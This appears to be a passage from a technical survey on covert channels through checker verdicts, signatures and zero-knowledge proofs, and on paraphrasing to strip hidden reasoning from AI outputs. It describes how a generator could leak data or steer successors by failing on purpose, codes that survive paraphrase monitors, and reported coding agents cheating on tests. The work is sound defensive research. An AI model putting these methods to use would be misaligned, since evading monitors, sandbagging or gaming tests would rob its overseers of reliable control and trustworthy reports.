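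Suppose a database holds three different numbers, a, b and c, and the user has learned that the largest is 9. The user now asks for the larger of a and b. If that number is less than 9, the answer would show that c is 9, so the auditor refuses in order to protect c. If it is 9, the answer doesn't determine any of the three numbers, so the auditor gives it. A user who gets a refusal therefore knows that c is 9.

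*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) addressed this problem. *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov's lecture slides on that paper, gives two more examples. In the first, the user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest, but the auditor refuses. The largest can't be less than 5, or the sum would be too small. If it were more than 5, the answer would leave every individual number uncertain, so the auditor would have given it. The largest must therefore be exactly 5, as must the other two, so the refusal has revealed the whole database.

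The second example combines a refusal with an answer that looks harmless. Three numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop the user from learning any of them to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two. The user infers that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100, because only then would the sum reveal too much. The auditor then answers that the second and third numbers add up to 50. This rules out a second number near 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. The auditor checked the new answer against its earlier answers but did not account for what its refusal had disclosed.

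The remedy is for the auditor to decide whether to refuse without looking at the private data, using only the questions so far and the earlier answers. The user already has this information and could predict every refusal by applying the same rule, so a refusal reveals nothing new. Such an auditor is called *simulatable* because a program without access to the data can reproduce its decisions.

A simulatable auditor that has given 9 as the largest of the three numbers considers every possible answer to the second question. Some of them would reveal c, so it refuses whatever the true answer is. The user can no longer tell from the refusal whether c is 9, but the auditor also withholds some harmless answers. If the three numbers are independent draws from the same distribution, c is the largest only one time in three. In the other two-thirds of cases, the original auditor would have answered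 without disclosing any number exactly.

For some data, such a strict rule would permit no answers. Suppose each person's value is 0 or 1, and users ask for sums. As Shmatikov points out, the sum for any group could equal the size of the group, which would show that everyone in it has a 1. An auditor that refuses whenever some possible answer would be revealing must therefore refuse every sum. It could answer more questions by looking at the actual values first, but then its refusals would leak information again.

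*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a different approach for sums, maxima, minima and other statistics. The auditor works out what each refusal discloses and accounts for it in later decisions. In Shmatikov's second example, an auditor that did this could have withheld the sum of 50. Operators can also add random noise to the data or the answers, but this makes the answers less accurate.

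### Searching for a hidden specification

A checker can also reveal a secret specification through its verdicts. Suppose an electricity company keeps the maximum safe load of a power line secret, and the checker rejects any plan that exceeds it. If the limit is a whole number of megawatts from 1 to 1,024, a plan with a load of 513 megawatts passes only if the limit is in the upper half of that range. The generator can keep halving the remaining range this way and find the exact limit from ten verdicts. The rejected plans may look to an operator like reasonable attempts to use the line fully.

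The generator takes longer to find a secret if it can test only one value at a time. Suppose the specification forbids delivery vehicles from passing one secret site out of 1,024. If each route passes one site, the generator may need 1,023 tries to find the secret site, for the same reason that Askarov's counting program is slow. If a route can pass 512 sites, each verdict rules out half of the remaining sites, and ten tries are again enough. Limiting the size of plans can therefore slow the leak as much as limiting their number.

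Detailed reasons make the search unnecessary. A message that a plan overloads the line by 37 megawatts reveals the limit after one rejection.

Verdicts can't reveal a specification that is already public. A generator that has the specification, the checker's code and all the data the checker uses can compute every verdict itself, like the user of a simulatable auditor. Private data can still leak through a public rule, as a taxpayer's records might through Avni and colleagues' tax rule.

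Publishing the specification also lets a generator look for gaps in it without submitting anything, so the operator loses the warning that a series of odd rejections might have given. Even after publication, the generator can still send messages to outsiders by choosing when to fail.

### Scores on a hidden test set

Machine-learning competitions show how quickly repeated feedback can expose a secret. The organizer publishes test questions and keeps the answers secret. Contestants submit answers, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. A contestant who sees exact scores can change one answer at a time and note whether the score rises or falls. For 10,000 yes-or-no questions, this method reveals every answer in 10,001 submissions.

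A less direct attack needs fewer submissions to produce a misleading score. The contestant submits 1,000 lists of random answers and flips every answer in any list that scored below 50 per cent, which brings the average score to about 50.4 per cent. Answering each question by a majority vote of the lists then scores about 60 per cent, or about 79 per cent with 10,000 lists. The contestant has learned nothing about the subject and would still get half of any new questions wrong.

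Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied how to prevent this kind of overfitting. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, limited how often contestants could submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reported scores. It also used a separate part of the test data for the final ranking, which protects that ranking, but scores on the public leaderboard can still be inflated. Blum and Hardt observe that the error of such a leaderboard can grow in proportion to √k, where k is the number of submissions.

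Rounding the scores slows the attack with random lists but doesn't stop it. If the leaderboard shows whole percentages, about a third of the lists will still get a displayed score other than 50 per cent, and the contestant can use those.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, reveals a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin η, and otherwise shows the previous best again. It also rounds each new score to a multiple of η. Almost all the random lists score within two percentage points of 50 per cent, so with a margin of five points the leaderboard would keep showing 50 and the contestant would learn nothing useful from them.

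They state their guarantee in terms of *loss*, which in this example is the share of wrong answers. The *leaderboard error* is the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the loss on display and the true loss of the best submission so far. The true loss is the loss that submission's method would have on the whole population from which the organizer drew the test questions. For k submissions and n test questions, a suitable η keeps the leaderboard error, with high probability, below a constant times

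(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

They also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than some constant times (log k/n)^(1/2). The Ladder therefore isn't known to be the best possible, but its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than with its square root.

The proof works by counting bits. Loss lies between 0 and 1, so it can improve by η only about 1/η times. For all other submissions, the leaderboard repeats the previous score, so a list of when each improvement happened and what the new score was records everything the leaderboard has shown. Blum and Hardt show that this list fits in B = (1/η + 2) log₂(4k/η) bits.

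With η = 0.05, the record of 1,000 submissions takes at most 358 bits, and the record of a million takes at most 578. A leaderboard that showed all 1,000 scores, rounded to the same steps, could reveal up to 4,392 bits. The same limit applies to outgoing messages, so a generator can't send outsiders more than 358 bits through its Ladder scores from 1,000 submissions.

The number of bits matters because a contestant with a fixed strategy can respond to B bits of feedback in at most 2ᴮ ways. The organizer only needs a test set large enough to give accurate scores for all the submissions that could result, which include the ones the contestant actually makes.

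This guarantee is weak for a test set of ordinary size. With 10,000 questions, 1,000 submissions and η = 0.05, Blum and Hardt's argument gives 99 per cent confidence that the error is below about 16 percentage points, but the attack with random lists produces an error of only 10 points even on an unprotected leaderboard. The guarantee becomes useful with more submissions. With 10,000 submissions, it limits the error to about 17 points, while the same attack on an unprotected leaderboard reaches 29.

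In experiments the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. When Blum and Hardt simulated an attack, the accuracy of Kaggle's method fell rapidly with the number of submissions, but the Ladder showed only a small bias. They also used a version of the Ladder with no settings to adjust to score submissions from a real Kaggle competition. The leaderboard was nearly the same as Kaggle's, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, this test shows only that the Ladder did little harm to honest contestants. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from the simulated attack.

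A contestant with several accounts can get around the limit, because each account has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that keeping the error within ε for M accounts requires roughly M/ε³ test questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so ten accounts would need about ten times as many questions as one. Copies of a generator that share their results would count as separate accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest attaching a Ladder to each place in the ranking instead of to each contestant, so that extra accounts don't help.

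### Coding agents and visible scores

AI agents that write and test software now get feedback of this kind many times during a task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) collects evidence that they sometimes exploit it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. If METR had counted those attempts as successes, o3 would have scored well above human experts. On SpecBench, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the gap between agents' results on visible and held-out tests grew with the size of the task.

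In another experiment described there, a user who saw only the score on a public evaluation file repeatedly pressed the agent to raise it. Agents sometimes raised the score without improving on a hidden evaluation, mostly by copying the public answers into their predictions or training on them. Because the agents could read those answers directly, this experiment doesn't measure how much they could infer from scores, but it suggests that an agent under pressure will use whatever information about the test it can get.

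Overfitting can also happen without anyone intending to cheat. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *adaptive overfitting*, in which developers repeatedly evaluate a model on the same benchmark and adjust it based on the results, so information about the benchmark gets into the model through their decisions. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) concerns a related effect in searches that use language models, where selection for high scores takes the place of an attacker.

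Repeated feedback doesn't always have this effect. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), an automated search improved AI agents step by step, and their scores on held-out data kept rising, whereas overfitting would normally make them peak and then fall. On PaperFindingBench, a test of finding scientific papers, one series of agents went from 0.05 to 0.47 over five checkpoints. The paper attributes the gains to general changes that each addressed a whole class of failures. This is encouraging for training from verdicts, but a generator trying to learn a hidden specification would choose its submissions for what they reveal rather than for how well they score.

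In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel (2026) argues that rankings based on average scores often do not hold under new conditions, and cites competitions in which the order changed between public and hidden tests. Patel considers the evidence too thin to confirm the broader position. Changes in rank are only indirect evidence of leakage, because a weaker contestant can rank higher for other reasons, including chance.

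### What the remedies cost

Christiano's fixed ten-minute reply removes the timing channel if the operator also treats a stalled or crashed generator as a failure. But every reply then takes ten minutes, so a generator that needs each verdict before its next attempt could try only 144 times a day, even if most checks took two seconds. A shorter limit would speed this up but would reject valid artifacts that take longer to check. As a compromise, the operator could release replies only at set times, say after 1, 10, 100 or 600 seconds, though the choice among four times can still carry 2 bits.

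In the example with six reasons, leaving out the reasons reduces the limit from 2.8 bits per submission to one. The reduction can be much larger when the reason is free text. An error message that quotes a faulty line passes on whatever the generator wrote in that line. But reasons help developers find faults. Tailor points out that a message that passes content moderation but fails the check on the chain of earlier messages has usually been altered after the agent wrote it, or is out of date. Without the reason code, developers might look for an error in the agent's reasoning instead.

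The operator could give developers the total for each reason at the end of a period instead of a reason for each rejection. For 1,000 submissions and six reasons, the totals can carry at most about 50 bits, compared with 2,807 for the full list. The totals would show which fault is most common, but developers would still need access to individual artifacts to repair it. They could examine the artifacts on an isolated machine, but anyone who reads them becomes a possible receiver of hidden messages.

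A cap on tries limits leaks in both directions, but it makes hard problems less likely to be solved. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, a generator succeeds about 10 per cent of the time with ten tries, 63 per cent with 100, and more than 99 per cent with 500. If outsiders see only the number of the successful try, a cap of 10 leaves a channel of 3.5 bits and a cap of 100 leaves one of 6.7 bits. The cap has to cover all copies of the generator together and persist after a restart. Otherwise the generator gets extra tries, like a contestant with several accounts.

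Hiding failures from outsiders leaves fewer problems unsolved. The operator can let the generator try many times in private, then publish the result at a fixed hour each day. Outsiders see either an accepted artifact or none, which adds at most one bit a day to whatever the artifact carries. The generator still receives its verdicts, so this doesn't protect a hidden specification. It also conceals how often the system fails, which customers and regulators may want to know, but the operator could publish a rounded figure. If it rounded the number of failures in 1,000 tries to the nearest hundred, there would be only 11 possible figures, so the published one could carry at most 3.5 bits.

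A refusal rule that doesn't depend on the secret protects private data most completely, but it defeats the purpose of some checks. If the safe load of a power line is secret, a checker can't enforce the exact limit without revealing something about it. It could instead enforce a lower public limit. If the true limit were 800 megawatts and the public one 600, verdicts would reveal nothing about the true limit beyond what the public one implies, but the company would lose the use of 200 megawatts.

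These problems are harder to avoid in training, because a developer who trains a generator on verdicts wants it to learn from them. A million accept-or-reject verdicts can convey up to a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, about a hidden specification. Some of what the generator learns may be general skill and some may be details of the hidden tests, and the developer can't easily allow one without the other. Giving reasons for the verdicts would help the generator learn faster but would also reveal more. The Ladder would reveal less, but training usually makes many small improvements, and a margin of five points would hide most of them.

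Developers can avoid part of the problem by training on public specifications and practice data and keeping hidden tests for a final evaluation that never feeds back into training. Even then, using the hidden tests to choose between versions of a model reveals something about the tests. If developers test 20 versions and keep the best, the choice can carry up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, into the next round of development.

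Training on verdicts also gives the generator some influence over its successors. If it fails on purpose at one kind of task, it earns no reward there, so training won't strengthen that ability in the next version. If it succeeds with one kind of artifact and withholds another, training will favour the first. The later version is then the receiver, and it doesn't need access to the logs because training on the pattern of verdicts has already shaped its weights.

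## Digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

Nobody can list every proof of a theorem or every acceptable plan, so estimates of how much hidden information they can carry are rough. Digital signatures are just as easy to check, and the valid ones are much easier to count. Cryptographers have studied messages hidden in valid signatures since the early 1980s, and for some schemes they can prove that a signature cannot carry a hidden message. Their results also apply directly to checked AI systems whose artifacts come with signatures or other cryptographic certificates.

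### Many valid signatures for one message

A signer computes a signature from a message and a secret *signing key*, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In many schemes, the signer also draws a new random number for each signature. Different numbers give different signatures on the same message, and all of them pass the check.

Simmons worked out how much room this leaves in two schemes. If the numbers involved are ℓ bits long, a signed message takes about 3ℓ bits, of which ℓ carry the message and ℓ protect against forgery. The other ℓ bits are spare, because each message has about 2^ℓ valid signatures. With 1,000-bit numbers, a signer could hide about 1,000 bits in the signature of a 1,000-bit message. J. M. Pollard broke one of the schemes within a week of Simmons's talk, but the other, devised by Taher ElGamal, has the same channel.

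A receiver needs the signing key to read all the spare bits, and could use it to forge the signer's signatures. In *The Newton Channel*, Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues describe how fewer bits can be hidden if the signer keeps the key secret. The number of hidden bits per signature is then about the binary logarithm of the number of tries the signer is willing to make, so 10 bits take about a thousand tries and 20 bits about a million.

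Simmons asked whether a signer could have a large channel without compromising its key. Anderson and colleagues found one in ElGamal's scheme, but its capacity in bits equals the number of key bits the signer gives away. The US government's Digital Signature Algorithm avoids this channel through its choice of mathematical group, but it still uses a random number, so the slower channel remains.

This research started with a case from nuclear arms control. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that in 1978 the United States considered a protocol for showing the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos, without revealing which silos held them. A sensor would report only whether a missile was present, but ten bits hidden in a single signature would be enough to identify the silo. Anderson and colleagues point out that this information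 could have helped the Soviet Union plan a first strike.

### Unique signatures and promised ones

In a *unique* signature scheme, only one signature passes the check for each message and public key, so M = 1 and the choice of signature carries no bits. The basic form of RSA has this property. In a toy version with the public numbers 33 and 3, a signature on the message 5 is a number from 0 to 32 whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The only such number is 14, whose cube is 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5.

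The checker must require a number below 33. Otherwise, it would also accept 47, 80 and so on, and the channel would reopen. A badly chosen key could also reopen it. If the signer had chosen 21 instead of 33, then 1, 4 and 16 would all be valid signatures on the message 1, because each of their cubes leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 21. With numbers of realistic size, an outsider who can't factor the modulus has no easy way to notice such a key. To prevent this, an operator could create the key or demand a proof that it has the right form.

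Ed25519, a widely used modern scheme, looks like another solution because it is deterministic, meaning that an honest signer always produces the same signature on the same message. The signer computes the number needed for each signature by hashing the message together with part of the secret key, instead of drawing it at random. This protects honest signers, since a faulty source of random numbers can expose the signing key.

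A dishonest signer can ignore the rule and use any of about 2²⁵² other numbers. The checker can't repeat the calculation without the secret, so it only tests an equation that holds whichever number the signer used. Two different signatures on one message would prove that the signer broke the rule, but a signer can avoid this by never signing the same message twice. Ed25519 signing is therefore deterministic only if the signer follows the rule, and its signatures are not unique, because the checker accepts many for the same message. Similarly, if a generator promises to submit the shortest proof it can find, the checker can't confirm that it did.

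A deterministic rule can close the channel if the checker can recompute the number. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, by Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, summarizes work on shared-key encryption by Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, who showed that tampered software can leak secrets, essentially undetectably, through any such scheme that uses random numbers and keeps no record of earlier messages. They recommended schemes in which each message has only one valid encrypted form, for example by using a counter instead of a random number. The recipient knows what the counter should be and can reject anything else.

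### Randomizing what the sender chose

Instead of forbidding the choice, a third party can overwrite it. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz imagine a user whose own computer may be working for an adversary. A *reverse firewall* sits between that computer and the outside world and alters the messages passing through. They ask three things of it:

- If the computer works correctly, the firewall doesn't break the protocol.
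- The protocol's security guarantees hold however the computer behaves.
- The computer can't leak information through the firewall.

They define the last property, *exfiltration resistance*, through a game. An adversary designs a tampered program and then sees messages from a firewall that has either this program or a correct one behind it. The firewall passes if no efficient adversary can guess which program is behind it noticeably better than chance.

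ElGamal's encryption scheme, which Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz use as a building block, shows how this can work. The encrypted form of a message m is the pair (gʳ, m·yʳ), where g and y are public and r is the sender's random number. The firewall draws its own random number s and multiplies the first part by gˢ and the second by yˢ. The result is (gʳ⁺ˢ, m·yʳ⁺ˢ), which is another valid encryption of m. The exponents wrap around like the hours on a clock, so adding a random s makes every exponent equally likely, whatever r was, and the final pair contains no trace of the sender's r.

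The firewall does this without the decryption key and without learning m. Users need to trust it no more than they trust the network that carries the messages. They can also install several in a row, and security holds as long as at least one of them works properly.

This method requires a public operation that turns any valid form into another valid form with the same content. When applied at random, the operation must also produce the same distribution of results from every starting point, including forms built by a dishonest sender. An earlier method for *garbled circuits*, which are encrypted programs that another party can run, met this condition only for circuits that the sender had built honestly. A dishonest circuit remained recognizable after randomization, so Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz had to design a new version. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2016) build firewalls for several widely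 used protocols from a single algebraic tool in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewall via Malleable Smooth Projective Hash Functions*. In *Subversion-resilient signatures*, Ateniese, Magri and Venturi protect every signature scheme that allows re-randomization, counting unique signatures as a special case.

A firewall must also handle a sender that deliberately breaks the rules. In one protocol, the firewall replaces an illegal value in the sender's first message with a random legal one, which anyone can produce, so the illegal value conveys nothing. But replacing an invalid signature with a valid one requires the signing key, so a signer can still send a bit by producing an invalid signature, just as a generator can by producing a proof that is rejected. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also define a weaker guarantee that covers only tampered programs that keep the protocol working. Neither this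 guarantee nor the stronger one covers timing, which they say a real firewall must control separately.

No firewall can remove a message that the protocol is designed to deliver. In a *commitment scheme*, the sender fixes a hidden value and reveals it later. A firewall can randomize the commitment, but Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point out that no firewall can stop the sender from leaking information to the recipient through the value itself. Similarly, randomizing an ElGamal encryption removes the sender's choice of the random value r but not of the message m.

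### What an observer cannot detect

Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* that, under fairly mild conditions, an observer cannot recognize which messages contain hidden text. If an observer could, altering messages would be unnecessary. The theorem uses *min-entropy*, a measure of unpredictability. If the most likely next message has probability p, the min-entropy is log₂(1/p) bits, so more than one bit means every message has a probability below one half.

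Suppose that sender and receiver share a secret key, and that each block of ordinary traffic always has more than one bit of min-entropy, whatever came before it. If *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptography assumes, the sender can hide text so that no efficient observer without the key can distinguish the result from ordinary traffic. Hopper and colleagues also observe the converse, so undetectable hidden text is possible exactly when one-way functions exist. Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues (2009), in *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees*, proved a version for single messages that holds even against observers with unlimited computing power, but it needs a key whose length grows in proportion to the message.

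The theorem depends on what an honest generator would submit, not on how many artifacts the checker would accept. Suppose 1,024 plans are acceptable but an honest generator submits the same one nine times out of ten. A free choice among the plans would carry 10 bits, but an observer who knew how an honest generator behaves would soon notice one that used them all. The min-entropy of a single plan is only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. However, a block in the theorem can span several messages. If the draws are independent, seven plans together have about 1.06 bits of min-entropy, so the theorem applies to blocks of seven. Hidden messages must be sent more slowly when the honest generator is more predictable, but an observer can be sure of spotting a change only when it is fully predictable.

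The proof also assumes that the sender can draw fresh samples of ordinary traffic as often as it needs, each with the same history. Hopper and colleagues warn that a person may not manage this and that a real warden could exploit the resulting flaws. A language model that can run repeatedly on the same input comes much closer to meeting this assumption. It is less clear whether a model could do the necessary calculations unaided. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that cryptographically strong methods usually need much deeper circuits than one pass through a language model provides. That obstacle matters less for a generator that can write and run code. The agenda also lists as an open problem whether theory can bound how much information AI systems can hide in natural language.

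A warden may be able to remove hidden text even where detecting it is impossible. Hopper and colleagues note that a warden who replaced every message with a fresh draw from ordinary traffic would destroy whatever the messages hid. They also proved that hidden text can survive a warden who can make only limited changes, for example to 1 per cent of the bits.

### A dishonest prover's zero-knowledge proof

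A signer could try to prove that it followed Ed25519's rule without revealing its key. The usual tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. However, these proofs need random numbers, which give the prover a new set of choices.

A classic example uses graph colouring, the problem behind register allocation. The prover knows a valid colouring with three colours. In each round, it randomly picks one of the six ways to rearrange the colours and seals the new colour of every point in a digital envelope. The verifier names one line, and the prover opens the envelopes at its two ends. An honest verifier sees two different colours in random order, which it could have made up itself, so it learns nothing about the colouring. A prover without a valid colouring risks being caught in every round.

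This protects an honest prover's secret from the verifier, but a dishonest prover can still choose the swaps to spell out a payload. A receiver who already knows the original colouring can identify each swap from the two opened colours and gain log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, per round. More rounds make the proof more convincing, but they also give the channel more capacity. If the graph has 100 lines, a prover without a valid colouring may have only a 1 per cent chance of getting caught in any one round, so it takes 1,375 rounds to bring its overall chance of success below one in a million. Over those rounds, the swaps alone could carry about 3,550 bits, and the random numbers used in the envelopes could carry more.

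A reverse firewall can help here. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz point to older work by Burmester and colleagues that provides zero-knowledge proofs with reverse firewalls for every statement in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls for Interactive Proof Systems* (Ganesh, Magri and Venturi, 2020) studies the related case of an honest prover who doesn't trust her own computer. All these methods need someone to alter the messages in transit.

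### Fixing the randomness before the secret arrives

*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*, by Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, aims to prevent hidden messages using an observer who only watches. Hopper's theorem says that hidden communication is always possible, and undetectable, in any system with some entropy. The protocol therefore begins with a *preprocessing phase*, before the prover receives the statement, in which the prover and verifier each publish one message that fixes the random numbers they will use later. This removes the entropy from the *execution phase*, where each step has only one acceptable form and the observer can check that both sides kept to it.

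This would protect a government computer that holds classified data and is infected with a virus after preprocessing. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also describe a company that lets customers query a secret classifier and proves that each answer is correct. With ordinary zero-knowledge proofs, a virus could slowly leak the whole classifier through the random numbers in the proofs.

Their definition is again a game. After preprocessing, the sender receives a random bit. The sender and receiver win if the receiver names the bit correctly and the observer accepts the exchange. The protocol is steganography-free if they can't win noticeably more than half the time. A sender could complete the exchange when the bit is 1 and break it off when the bit is 0. The receiver would always know the bit, but the pair would win only half the time, because the observer rejects the broken exchanges. A protocol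 that meets the definition can therefore still carry a signal through deliberate failures, but the observer will see those failures.

Only one of the two parties has to be honest during preprocessing. The other may hide a payload in its preprocessing message, so the guarantee covers only what comes after preprocessing. An operator who played the verifier honestly at this stage would not have to trust the generator. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that if both parties cheat from the start, steganography-free zero-knowledge proofs are impossible except for problems that a fast randomized program can solve.

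Their theorem applies to statements with a unique *witness*, a secret solution that makes the statement true. The protocol is steganography-free if no team of prover and verifier can get a false statement accepted, and two separate teams can't produce different records that the observer accepts. They build such protocols for all problems in NP. The one-time version assumes one-way functions that never give the same output for two inputs and that resist very long attacks. The reusable version also needs fully homomorphic encryption, the kind of tool Christiano suggested for boxing an AI.

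Requiring a unique record is compatible with zero knowledge because the rule covers only teams that cannot communicate. To prove that a verifier learns nothing, cryptographers describe a *simulator* that produces convincing records without the witness, usually by running the verifier, rewinding it and trying again. This creates several records, but the rule allows them because the simulator uses information from its first attempt in the second, which separate teams could not do.

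Cryptographers often prove a statement by first converting it into a standard problem. If the conversion turns one solution into several, the prover can again choose among them. Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid this by working directly with circuits, where a statement is true if some input makes the circuit output 1.

In *Fair-Zero Knowledge*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) removed steganography from zero-knowledge proofs by using physical envelopes. Each verifier gives the prover one envelope, and the parties need this step only once. In *Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection*, Quach, Tyner and Wichs (2025) studied proofs that consist of a single message. The prover, who may be malicious, publishes a key once, and every later proof is then unique, in the sense that producing two different proofs of the same statement would require knowing two different witnesses. Quach and colleagues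 base this on *learning with errors*, a standard problem about solving equations that contain small random errors. They also show that without the published key, or without the restriction to unique witnesses, the task would require much stronger cryptographic tools. Their method leads to a passive monitor that can watch any kind of computation for hidden leaks.

### How Lean proofs and plans compare

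A Lean proof resembles a signature made with a random number, because many versions of the proof would pass the check, and the check doesn't show how the generator chose among them. A plan is unique, as an RSA signature is, only if its specification leaves a single option, as the quickest-first rule did for the storm repairs.

Re-randomization methods partly apply to machine-checked proofs too. A signature's random number means nothing to its users, so a third party can replace it without harming them. The order of 20 independent lemmas is equally meaningless, and a firewall could shuffle the lemmas at random instead of sorting them and remove the same 61 bits. Sorting is simpler and easier to verify for a Lean file, but an ElGamal encryption has to be re-randomized, because a publicly computable canonical form would let anyone see whether two encryptions contain the same message.

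The idea behind a proof is not interchangeable in this way. To hide whether the generator used Euclid's argument about primes or the one with Fermat numbers, a firewall would have to replace whichever it received with a random choice between the two, so it would need to know both. A warden who wants to replace each proof with a randomly drawn one faces the same obstacle. Drawing a new random number is easy, but drawing a new proof may take as much skill as finding the original. A new plan may be easy to draw but worse than the original, as when a lottery sets the order of repairs.

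With a zero-knowledge proof, the generator could show that it has a Lean proof without revealing it, and outsiders could verify the theorem without trusting an operator to check the file and delete it. But the generator could still send a message by choosing which Lean proof to use as the witness, since most theorems have many. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that their definition extends to statements with k witnesses, for which the observer would accept at most k different records. A generator that knew 1,024 proofs of a theorem could therefore send up to 10 bits without revealing any of them.

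The method fits better where a fixed rule allows only one answer, as in the tax calculation that Avni and colleagues describe. If a taxpayer has committed to a set of records in a form that can be opened in only one way, those records are the only witness to the statement that the published rule gives a certain amount. A steganography-free proof could then confirm the amount without revealing the records or leaving the prover a choice. In Avni and colleagues' ledger of concealed proofs, if the generator picks the random numbers that conceal an entry, the entry can carry a payload even if no auditor opens it. The operator can prevent this by sealing the entries itself, much as the customer writes the bill in Lampson's scheme.

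## Rewording by a second model

Many details of a proof or program, such as the choice between two synonyms in a comment, matter as little to its users as the random number in a signature, but nobody has a formula for replacing them all. An operator can instead have a second, trusted model reword the artifact while keeping its meaning, and release only the new version. Researchers call this *paraphrasing*. It doesn't require detecting a hidden message first, which can be impossible.

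### Noise instead of a count

An operator can count the forms that remain after normalization, but not those that remain after rewording by a second model. The second model changes some of the generator's choices and keeps others, so the receiver gets the hidden message with errors in it.

Suppose the generator encodes one bit in a choice between two synonyms, and the rewording model swaps them with probability p. The capacity of this choice is

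1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

For p = 0.4, that is about 0.029 bits, so 1,000 such choices can carry about 29 bits instead of 1,000.

The generator can get some of these bits through by repetition. If it repeats each bit in 101 choices, a receiver who takes the majority reads the bit correctly about 98 per cent of the time. A text with 1,000 choices can carry nine bits this way, and better codes come closer to 29. The operator could also supply the repetition by accident. A receiver who saw 101 separate rewordings of the same file could compare them and read each of the 1,000 original bits with the same reliability, so the operator should release only one rewording.

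If the model swaps the synonyms exactly half the time, the new word is independent of the old one and carries none of the hidden message. If it swaps them 40 per cent of the time, a second, independent rewording at the same rate raises the overall swap rate to 48 per cent, which leaves room for about 1.2 bits in 1,000 choices.

These figures assume that every choice is equally likely to change. Suppose the model fully randomizes 950 of the choices and never changes the other 50. It then changes 47.5 per cent of the choices on average. If that rate applied to every choice, only 1.8 bits would remain. But a generator that can identify the 50 stable choices can use them to send 50 bits, and rewording the text again wouldn't reduce that number.

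### Codes that survive

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing language models' text as a defence against reasoning hidden in it, and Anthropic later used paraphrasing to test its own models for hidden reasoning. Researchers have since found codes that survive paraphrasing. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) compared six codes under two kinds of rewording.

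In an experiment by Anwar and colleagues, a model summarizes a loan application and later, in a separate run, accepts or rejects the applicant from the summary. The correct decision is always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones, but the summary signals nationality only through a code. Financial details alone predict the correct decision about 70 per cent of the time. Anwar and colleagues trained the model in one code at a time until it made every decision correctly. They then had the original, untrained model reword 1,000 summaries per code, with either mild or aggressive instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

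| Where the code lay | Original | Mild rewording | Aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 100 | 96 | 74 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 100 | 84 | 38 |
| Active or passive sentences | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Invented doubts about missing information | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

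Mild rewording removed only the code based on active and passive sentences. Aggressive rewording weakened all four codes in the format and wording, though perhaps less than the figures suggest. A score of 38 per cent is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the new text may still have depended on the original word choice. A receiver who reversed each decision would have been right 62 per cent of the time.

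The last two codes survived because they were part of the meaning. In the final one, the summary described the same education and occupation as strengths in an English applicant and weaknesses in a Welsh one, so any rewording that keeps the meaning also keeps the code.

Aggressive rewording also damaged the content. A model compared samples of the summaries before and after rewording, and found damage in 16 per cent of those reworded aggressively and 3 per cent of those reworded mildly. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount.

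Since lost facts can also lead to wrong decisions, Anwar and colleagues used a second measure, the *steganographic gap*. It compares how much a text helps a receiver who knows the code with how much it helps a trusted model that doesn't. For the code in how the facts were read, the gap was 28 percentage points with the original summaries and 30 after aggressive rewording. For the code in the headings, the gap fell from 52 points to 13.

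They also trained a small rewording model to close this gap without changing the receiver's answers. The test text tracked a series of coin flips and used code words for heads and tails. The trained model almost eliminated the gap, mainly by making the hidden content useful to the outsider too. This can expose a message without shortening it. Training requires a task on which knowing the message makes a measurable difference, and an operator may not know which task that is.

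Anwar and colleagues planted all six codes themselves, and they note that codes that emerge during training may be easier to disrupt. They also expect mathematical reasoning to leave less room than loan summaries for codes carried by the meaning of the text. But even in mathematical reasoning, the choice of which approach to try first can carry a signal.

### Traits that pass through training data

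A model's outputs can influence another model even if nobody has hidden a message in them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a *teacher* model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out any answers that referred to the trait, trained a *student* model on the rest, and asked the student about its favourite animal. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before training.

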